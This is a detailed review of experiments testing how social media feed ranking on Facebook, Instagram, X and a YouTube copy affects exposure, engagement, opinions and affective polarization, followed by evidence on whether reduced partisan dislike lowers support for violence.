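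People given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on other apps instead. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose 36% and time on YouTube rose 20%, or about 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the whole study.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook during those months. Posts from politically like-minded sources made up 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the ranked one. The share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, because more of the chronological feed came from moderate or mixed sources. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

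These changes had no detectable effect on survey measures of issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or reported turnout. The researchers suggest that three months may have been too short, and that participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. The test also changed two things at once, since people with the chronological feed saw different posts and spent less time looking at them.

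### Feeds with fewer reshares or like-minded sources

Two companion experiments kept Facebook's ranking but removed or demoted some posts. In the first, a randomly chosen group of the roughly 23,000 participants saw no reshared posts for three months. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group, saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about current events. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshares leave people better informed on balance because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

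Removing reshares had no detectable effect on polarization, belief in the legitimacy of the election or support for political violence. Saying in a survey that violence is acceptable is very different from attacking someone, but it is closer to violence than a rating of the other party is.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months, Meta demoted all posts in the treated group's feeds from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's political leaning. Among the 23,377 users in the study, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of the feed in the treated group and 53.7% in the control group. Treated users also saw less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but they were more likely to engage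 with the like-minded posts they still saw.

The researchers found no significant change in eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans and people who saw a lot of political content, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

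One reason may be that politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed. Participants in the control group saw about 267 posts a day, so if their feeds had a similar mix, the treatment cut like-minded political posts from about 10 a day to about 6. People could easily make up the difference from television or conversation. Nyhan and colleagues chose for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might have polarized people more than reducing it calmed them.

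### The emergency measures of November 2020

All three experiments ran through the 2020 election, when Meta was changing its ranking algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group's ranked feed therefore differed from Facebook's normal one for much of the study.

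Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between election day, November 3, 2020, and early March 2021. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of Guess and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

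A rough calculation shows how much. The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them from election day onwards. Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100, so that the ranked feed's average is 59.1. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed without them would have averaged

$$\frac{59.1}{\frac{40}{91}+\frac{51}{91}\times 0.76}\approx 68$$

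The ordinary algorithm would then have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The true difference could be even smaller, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect. But the measures would have to be much stronger than estimated to account for the whole difference.

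The measures' effect on the polarization result is harder to determine. If they made the ranked feed calmer, they also made it more like the chronological feed, and switching between more similar feeds is less likely to change anyone's attitudes. Nobody outside Meta can estimate how much this affected the result, because the company has not published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

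Guess and colleagues replied that the change in the control group may affect how far their results generalize but not their validity (Beckwith 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*). They agreed that readers should not apply the results to other versions of the algorithm and said the original paper had noted this. Meta told *Science* editor Holden Thorp that it had been open about the measures (Courthouse News, *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*). Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. *Science* said in an editorial that the measures may have affected the paper's conclusions (Slashdot, *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*).

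Their distinction is sound, because random assignment still gives a fair comparison with whatever ranking was running at the time. But as Bagchi and colleagues note, their paper also suggested that feed algorithms might not be the underlying reason for trends like growing polarization. Three months of an unusual version of the algorithm is weak evidence for such a general claim.

### Meta's part in the project

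Meta paid for the research, employed some of the authors and could reject a study design, though only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. Wagner called the studies rigorous but wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". He also said, in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics could not have written some of the papers without the collaboration.

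The dispute about independence has continued. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that outsiders cannot replicate findings that rely on a platform's own classifiers. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used Facebook's internal software to estimate each user's political leaning. The reply also objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, project members González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over data but reject the charge that Meta controlled how the researchers coded their variables.

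*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the 2020 election studies for using a stricter statistical standard than Meta's own research on Facebook's benefits for well-being. The election studies corrected for the number of tests, which makes null results more likely, whereas the well-being research had counted results as significant at the 10% level. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so this is a better argument against the well-being research than against the election studies. Still, Meta's published findings on benefits and harms had to meet different standards, which matters when comparing them.

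The clearest problem is how Meta described the findings. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (*Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, 2023). Just Security's *The Meta Studies* reports that Talia Stroud, one of the project's two academic leads, said this was "not the statement we would make". It adds that no serious analyst believes Meta's platforms "alone" caused polarization, so evidence against that idea does little to clear the company.

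Meta did not repeat the project for the next election cycle, as US senator Edward Markey complained in *Senator Markey Letter to Meta on Research*. So there is no comparable test of Facebook's ranking without the emergency measures.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could run their 2023 experiment without X's permission because X let every user choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them $2.50 to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one. Because participants started on different feeds, random assignment produced two experiments. One compared 580 chronological-feed users who switched to the ranked feed with 626 who stayed, and the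 other compared 1,841 ranked-feed users who switched to the chronological feed with 1,918 who stayed.

The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative opinions or, in the last row, stronger partisanship and affective polarization.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
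| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had a significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

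The mix of posts in the ranked feed may explain why opinions moved to the right. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

The result for affective polarization agrees with the Facebook and Instagram study. One explanation is that people's feelings about the parties are too settled to change in a few weeks. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a change in these feelings after only a week of moving hostile posts on X up or down.

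### Lasting changes or different people?

The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported P-value for switching it off implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect on the combined measure of opinions, which excludes a liberal shift of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of those accounts. If they later switch to the chronological feed, they still see those accounts' posts. Turning the ranking on would therefore have a lasting effect on what people see, which turning it off would only partly undo.

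The researchers tested this with the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations. People who switched away from the ranked feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Among participants with the browser extension, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This fits the explanation, because those posts would still be there if the ranking were turned off again.

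Comparing all four groups gives some further support:

| Measure | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigating Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative about Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

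After seven weeks, opinions were similar among people who had switched to the ranked feed, people who had left it, and people who had used it throughout. Only those who stayed on the chronological feed differed. We would expect this pattern if the ranked feed changes opinions within weeks and the change lasts after people leave it.

This evidence has three weaknesses, though. Only 556 of the 2,387 people with data on followed accounts had started on the chronological feed, and the comparison of feeds used far fewer people. The experiment did not assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so people may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. Since the ranked feed was the default, many chronological users had probably tried it before. If a few weeks of ranking had a lasting effect, those people should already have been following the accounts it promotes.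 They may have left the ranked feed before X began promoting the accounts that mattered in 2023, but the study has no data on this.

A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of users react differently. People have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree (63% compared with 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% compared with 68%). A feed with far fewer news posts might affect them more. But the asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted each group to match the other's measured characteristics. They acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as how much people want to control what they see.

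The effect of switching on is still causal, because chronological users were switched at random. It is uncertain whether the ranked feed had the same effect on the other 76% when they first used it. A better test would give people the ranked feed for some weeks and then take it away. If they kept their new opinions and followed accounts, the explanation would no longer depend on comparing two different kinds of users.

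### Why a null result does not clear the algorithm

Suppose that ranking affects a person's opinions $Y$ both through the current feed and through lasting changes from earlier use:

$$Y=aR+bL$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the person's feed is ranked now and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is 1 if earlier ranking has changed whom they follow. Switching the ranking on for a new user eventually changes both, so its effect is $a+b$. Switching it off changes only $R$, so its effect is $-a$. If both groups on X respond in the same way, $a+b$ is about 0.12 and $-a$ is about 0.02, which makes $b$ about 0.14. The whole effect would then come from changes in whom people follow, which an experiment that switches the ranking off cannot detect.

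*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* compares this to testing a language app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

Gauthier and colleagues think this may be why the Facebook and Instagram study found no political effects. That study only switched ranking off, so it can't rule out this explanation. But the mechanism may have been weaker on Facebook, where people in 2020 mostly saw posts from friends, groups and Pages they had already chosen. X's ranked feed showed people many more posts from strangers. The null result on Facebook could mean either that ranking had little effect on these attitudes or that it had already changed them before the study began.

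### Effects on the people who write the posts

An individual trial changes what a participant reads but not what other people write. The 23,000 people in the Facebook test were about 1 in 10,000 of the 231 million Americans who used the platform each month. A politician with a million followers would have had about 100 of them in the trial, and fewer with a chronological feed. If angry posts got the politician more attention under Facebook's ranking, they still did so during the experiment. In that case, both groups saw posts written for a ranked feed, and comparing the groups could not detect any harm that ranking had done by encouraging those posts.

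*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the study by Guess and colleagues. In its own experiment, people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. It is unclear whether these reactions last.

Spillovers between friends can also be large. In one experiment described in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Facebook showed users a message that let them share that they had voted. The message led to about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing only treated and untreated users would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

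Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated what would happen if everyone's feed changed together (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*). They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. In every month, users spread their attention across more accounts, and the accounts' audiences became less divided into separate camps. Comparing individual survey answers could not detect this second change. However, they assumed that ranking shows people what similar users have retweeted, so the reduced division after removing the ranking is unsurprising.

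The simulation also takes the number of posts by each politician and news outlet from the real data, so it can't show whether they would post differently without ranking. To find out, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or language community for long enough that politicians and editors noticed which posts no longer did well.

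## Experiments that change which posts the feed favours

Researchers have also kept the ranked feed and changed only how it handles one kind of post, such as attacks on the other party, whereas switching the algorithm off removes everything it rewards at once. On X, showing people fewer hostile posts for a week made them about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and showing them more made them about two degrees colder.

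### What engagement ranking promotes

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. Companies call such a group a holdout. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this holdout, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to measure how far the ranking spread political posts. They defined amplification as

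$$\text{amplification}=\frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw them}}-1$$

A value of 100% means that ranking doubled the posts' reach.

Between April and August 2020, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Yet individual politicians' amplification was not significantly associated with their party. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians reach the same 10% of users in chronological feeds and each reach 20% in ranked feeds. Their party's reach doubles to 20% if they still reach the same people, but quadruples to 40% if they reach entirely different people.

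In the holdout, ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which does not support the idea that ranking favours political extremes. The comparison covers only the algorithm of 2020 and, because of spillovers, probably understates the effects of ranking. It also measured only who saw the posts, not how readers reacted.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to rate the top ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, mixed in random order. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than the newest ones, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

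For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so more use did not mean people were getting the political content they wanted.

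The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this drawback. The simulations drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected by Twitter's algorithm, so a platform with far more posts to choose from might get different results.

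Ranking can also favour particular people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of real users' feeds from before Twitter was renamed X, found that the ranked feed gave Elon Musk, the company's new owner, disproportionately more exposure than the chronological feed did.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile posts on X change how people feel about the other party. They changed the feed inside each participant's browser, so they did not need X's cooperation. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

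Participants installed a browser extension. Each time they loaded the "For You" feed, X's server sent a batch of about 35 posts, and the extension intercepted it before anything appeared on the screen. It passed the text to the researchers' server, where a small classifier picked out the political posts and a language model, GPT-3.5, checked each of these for eight features:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
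- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The server then reordered the posts and returned them to the browser. This added about three seconds to the feed's first load, so the researchers gave the control groups the same delay. The team's practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), stresses that such experiments should avoid delays and glitches that disrupt normal use. About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

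There were two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved each hostile post down by ten times the product of its position and its score. A post in fifth place with four of the features would drop 200 places, and few people scroll that far. In the second, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Both experiments began with three days of normal feeds, followed by seven days of treatment.

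The table compares each treated group with its control group. Warmth, anger and sadness are on 100-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the final survey | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
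| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The final-survey estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, so neither would be very convincing alone. But the two experiments randomized people separately and found opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

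The effect sizes are harder to interpret. Participants saw an average of about 17 hostile posts a day before the treatment, so the first experiment removed roughly 15 a day. The second added roughly 4, yet the effects were about equally large. Each inserted post may have had a stronger effect, since the extension chose from the 100 most hostile posts available. The confidence intervals are also wide, so the true effects could differ considerably from the estimates.

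Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, so a two-degree change is not necessarily a two-degree change in affective polarization.

Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the final survey came the day after the treatment ended. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then, so they were probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues point out that a platform could keep such a ranking running indefinitely, in which case the effect would not need to outlast the treatment to matter. It might still fade as people got used to the new feed.

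### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile posts attract attention, users may spend less time on a platform that demotes them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found a significant change when they hid toxic posts altogether (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025).

In one experiment, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube ran a browser extension for six weeks. For a randomly chosen group of them, it hid any text that software predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%. The group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

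A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain the drop in engagement. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again. A ranker that rewards clicks could therefore promote posts that people would rather avoid. In a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues likewise describe a trade-off between curbing toxicity and keeping users engaged.

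When people saw fewer toxic posts, their own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Changing the feed for everyone could therefore have a larger effect than changing it for a few participants. On Facebook, the toxicity of what people wrote fell about 0.4 times as much as the toxicity of what they saw. If that ratio held across a whole platform, a ranking change that directly cut toxicity by 10% would make people's own posts 4% less toxic, which would further reduce the toxicity others saw, and so on. The total drop would be about 10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 17%. This is only an illustration, because people may respond differently to a small change than to a large one.

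### Five alternative rankers

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms that tried to show people better posts, an alternative to hiding or demoting bad ones. Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans around the 2024 presidential election.

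Several of the rankers promoted "bridging" posts, which either show qualities such as compassion and reasoning or appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on an index of affective polarization that combines warmth towards each party with comfort with having friends in it. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.

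| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious or reasoned posts up | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
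| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied leanings | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| All five combined | | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) |

All five estimates are in the direction of less polarization, but their intervals overlap too much to show which ranker works best. The combined result is also fairly weak evidence. Its p-value is about 0.02, and the researchers had registered ten primary outcomes, so it would not be significant after a simple correction for the number of tests. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, which is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

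Stray and colleagues describe this effect as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the parties, while the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. Both studies found that changing the mix of posts can reduce hostility a little.

The experiment ran for six months, but the rankers started at different times in September and October, so participants had used them for three to four months by the final survey in January 2025. An effect measured after that long doesn't seem to depend on novelty. The extension was still running during the survey, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last after people returned to their normal feeds. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants answered the survey, although response rates were similar in the treated and control groups.

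One reason for the small effect may be that the treatment reached only part of people's social media use. The extension did not work on phones, and participants used the three platforms in their browsers for an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day. A platform could change the feed on every device.

The rankers did not reduce support for partisan violence. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.015 to 0.055), so any average reduction was probably tiny. The news ranker did not improve participants' knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes.

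Stray and colleagues' title describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement". They report that the five rankers together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32. However, these figures are almost identical to those for the first two rankers alone, even though Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so one of the two sets is probably wrong. The separate results still suggest that some changes to X's feed could reduce hostility without driving people away.

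### Partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The main worry about YouTube has been "rabbit holes", in which each recommended video is more extreme than the last. Milli and colleagues note that later research found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that many were already looking for such videos.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a website that mimicked YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on people's attitudes.

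The YouTube result does not contradict the results from X. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before answering questions about their views. Participants on X spent an average of about 44 minutes a day on their feeds, or around five hours over the week of treatment. The treatments also differed, because a video can argue for one side without insulting the other. The YouTube result is good evidence that a single session of slanted recommendations doesn't change many people's politics, but it can't rule out a gradual effect over months.

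### Messages against hate speech in Nigeria

In the experiments on X and YouTube, each person's treatment changed only what that person saw. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, also measured effects on people outside the experiment. They paid for ads on X in which Nigerian celebrities spoke out against ethnic hatred, and showed these ads to a random group of users who had posted, shared or liked such hatred before. They did not change X's ranking.

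The trial included 73,136 users and lasted 20 weeks. Hate posts fell by 2.5% across the treated group. X delivered ads to only 46% of that group, which implies a fall of about 5.5% among people who received them. About three-quarters of the reduction persisted over the next four months. The treated users also posted 4.6% less overall, so the ads may have made people less active rather than less hateful. The ads had no significant effect on the users whose posts had been most hateful.

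To look for spillovers, the researchers first compared participants who had many treated contacts with those who had few, and found no difference. This is unsurprising because only about 3% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the experiment.

They then examined 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often shared. The share of treated people in the audience varied between accounts. For each extra percentage point, treated and control participants together reposted 2.9% less of the account's hateful content. People outside the experiment, who had received no ads, reposted 2.1% less, although that estimate is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.075).

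Jahani and colleagues calculate that the campaign cut reposts of these accounts' hateful content by about 53% on average. They scaled up the effect of one percentage point of exposure to the accounts' actual exposure, so this figure is much less certain than the 2.5% fall among participants. An account's exposure was also only partly random, because the experiment randomized which participants received treatment but not how much of each account's audience was in the experiment. A fair comparison has to adjust for that share.

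The researchers think X's ranking algorithm spread the effect to people outside the experiment. When treated users stopped sharing an account's posts, the algorithm may have scored those posts as less interesting and shown them to fewer people. The researchers could not observe the ranking directly, but the pattern of reposts did not fit the simpler explanation that treated users had only stopped passing posts along to others. If they are right, an algorithm that ranks by engagement can spread the effects of a small change in behaviour well beyond the people who changed their behaviour.

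### How much today's rankers contribute

The experiments on X show that more or fewer hostile posts can change how people feel. To estimate how much X's actual ranking contributes, one would also need to know how many more hostile posts it shows than a realistic alternative would. In the simplest case,

$$\text{contribution}=s\,(E_{\text{current}}-E_{\text{alternative}})$$

Here $E$ is the number of hostile posts a person sees each day, and $s$ is the effect of one more such post on that person's hostility. Piccardi and colleagues roughly estimate $s$ for one week. They did not compare X's feed with a chronological one, so they have no estimate of the difference in brackets.

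Suppose a chronological feed would contain half as many hostile posts, similar to the drop in uncivil content when Facebook users switched to one. If the effect is proportional to the number of hostile posts removed, removing about 8 a day instead of 15 would make people about 1.2 degrees warmer towards the other party. If a chronological feed would contain just as many hostile posts, the ranking algorithm's contribution would be zero, although demoting those posts would still make people about two degrees warmer.

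An effect of 1.2 degrees is about 0.03 standard deviations of the gap in warmth that Stray and colleagues measured. The experiment that switched X's ranking on and off probably could not detect an effect that small, so ranking could still contribute slightly to affective polarization despite the null result.

Some evidence suggests that X's ranking puts more hostile posts in users' feeds. The 2023 audit found that Twitter's ranking did this, and Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones, so X's algorithm in 2024 may have promoted hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

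The alternative rankers are even less informative about the harm existing rankers do. Add News, for example, inserted posts that the platform had not chosen for that person's feed. Extra news could make people less hostile even if the original ranking had not made them more hostile.

The simple formula also leaves out long-term effects. Multiplying a one-week effect by years of use would greatly overstate the contribution if people eventually stop reacting to hostile posts, and would understate it if ranking encourages people to write more hostile posts.

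Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effects they measured to about three years of growth in American affective polarization, and Stray and colleagues compare theirs to about two and a half years. These comparisons do not mean that ranking caused that growth, which began decades before Facebook or Twitter existed.

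## Whether polarization leads to violence

Most experiments on feeds ask participants how they feel about their political opponents, but the most serious accusation against social media is that it leads to violence. The two-degree shift on X matters to that accusation only if people who dislike the other side more are also more willing to support or commit violence. Experiments in the United States offer little evidence that they are. Researchers have repeatedly made people warmer towards the other party, sometimes by much more than two degrees, and mostly found no matching fall in support for violence against it.

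### Making people like the other party more

People who dislike the other party might support violence for a separate reason, such as a general taste for conflict. To test whether the dislike itself matters, researchers reduce it in a randomly chosen group and check whether support for violence falls too.

In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) did this with a trust game. One player receives money and chooses how much to send to a second player. That amount is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player. The first player appeared to support the other party and sent either a large share of the money in all three rounds or nothing in any of them. Four of the five experiments used this game. The fifth corrected people's mistaken beliefs about the other party and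 asked them to think of a friend who belonged to it.

The experiments involved 12,341 people and reversed the equivalent of about three decades of growth in affective polarization. Participants became more comfortable with the idea of dealing with the other party's supporters. Their support for democratic norms and for partisan violence did not change.

Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, got the same result with three other treatments, including a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain. Dislike of the other party fell by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale, but support for violence did not detectably change.

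A change of a few points may be too small to matter. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far. It compared 25 treatments, chosen from 252 submissions, in a single experiment on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. On average, the treatments made people 5 points warmer towards the other party. The most effective, a video of British people bonding despite their political disagreements, reduced dislike by 10.5 points on a measure that also counted how much money people shared with a supporter of the other party.

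Only five of the 25 treatments significantly reduced support for partisan violence, and the largest reduction was 2.8 points. None of the four treatments that most reduced partisan dislike was among the four that most reduced support for violence. Across all 25, the correlation between the two effects was −0.02, whereas academics who study polarization had predicted 0.46 and practitioners 0.51.

The correlation is based on only 25 treatments, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.41 to 0.38, and only narrowly excludes the academics' prediction. Random error in the individual estimates also tends to pull the correlation towards zero. Support for violence had little room to fall, since it averaged 10.8 out of 100 in the control group, compared with 68.1 for dislike. The megastudy is therefore good evidence against a strong link between dislike and support for violence, but a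 weak one could still exist.

The treatments that did reduce support for violence mostly corrected exaggerated beliefs about the other party or showed politicians endorsing democratic principles. The most effective was a video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side was less extreme and dehumanized them less than they had thought. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* that people support violence partly because they greatly overestimate how much their rivals support it.

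This suggests that ranking could matter in a way that a question about warmth might miss. A feed full of the other side's most extreme posts might lead people to expect violence from their opponents and to justify violence in return, even if they disliked those opponents no more than before. Voelkel and colleagues think such feeds probably help erode democratic norms, but the megastudy did not test a feed.

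Partisan dislike may also contribute to violence through elections. Treatments that reduced it tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who violate democratic principles (a correlation of 0.56). *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) argues that partisan dislike weakens support for constitutional protections such as checks and balances. A politician elected despite violating these principles could later encourage attacks, but a survey taken minutes after a treatment can't measure that.

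The American results may not apply everywhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment with about 18,000 people in nine democracies. Some of them listed what they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. In Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, this made people warmer towards those supporters and strengthened their support for democratic rights. But across the nine countries combined, it did not change support for aggression against opponents, which was already very low.

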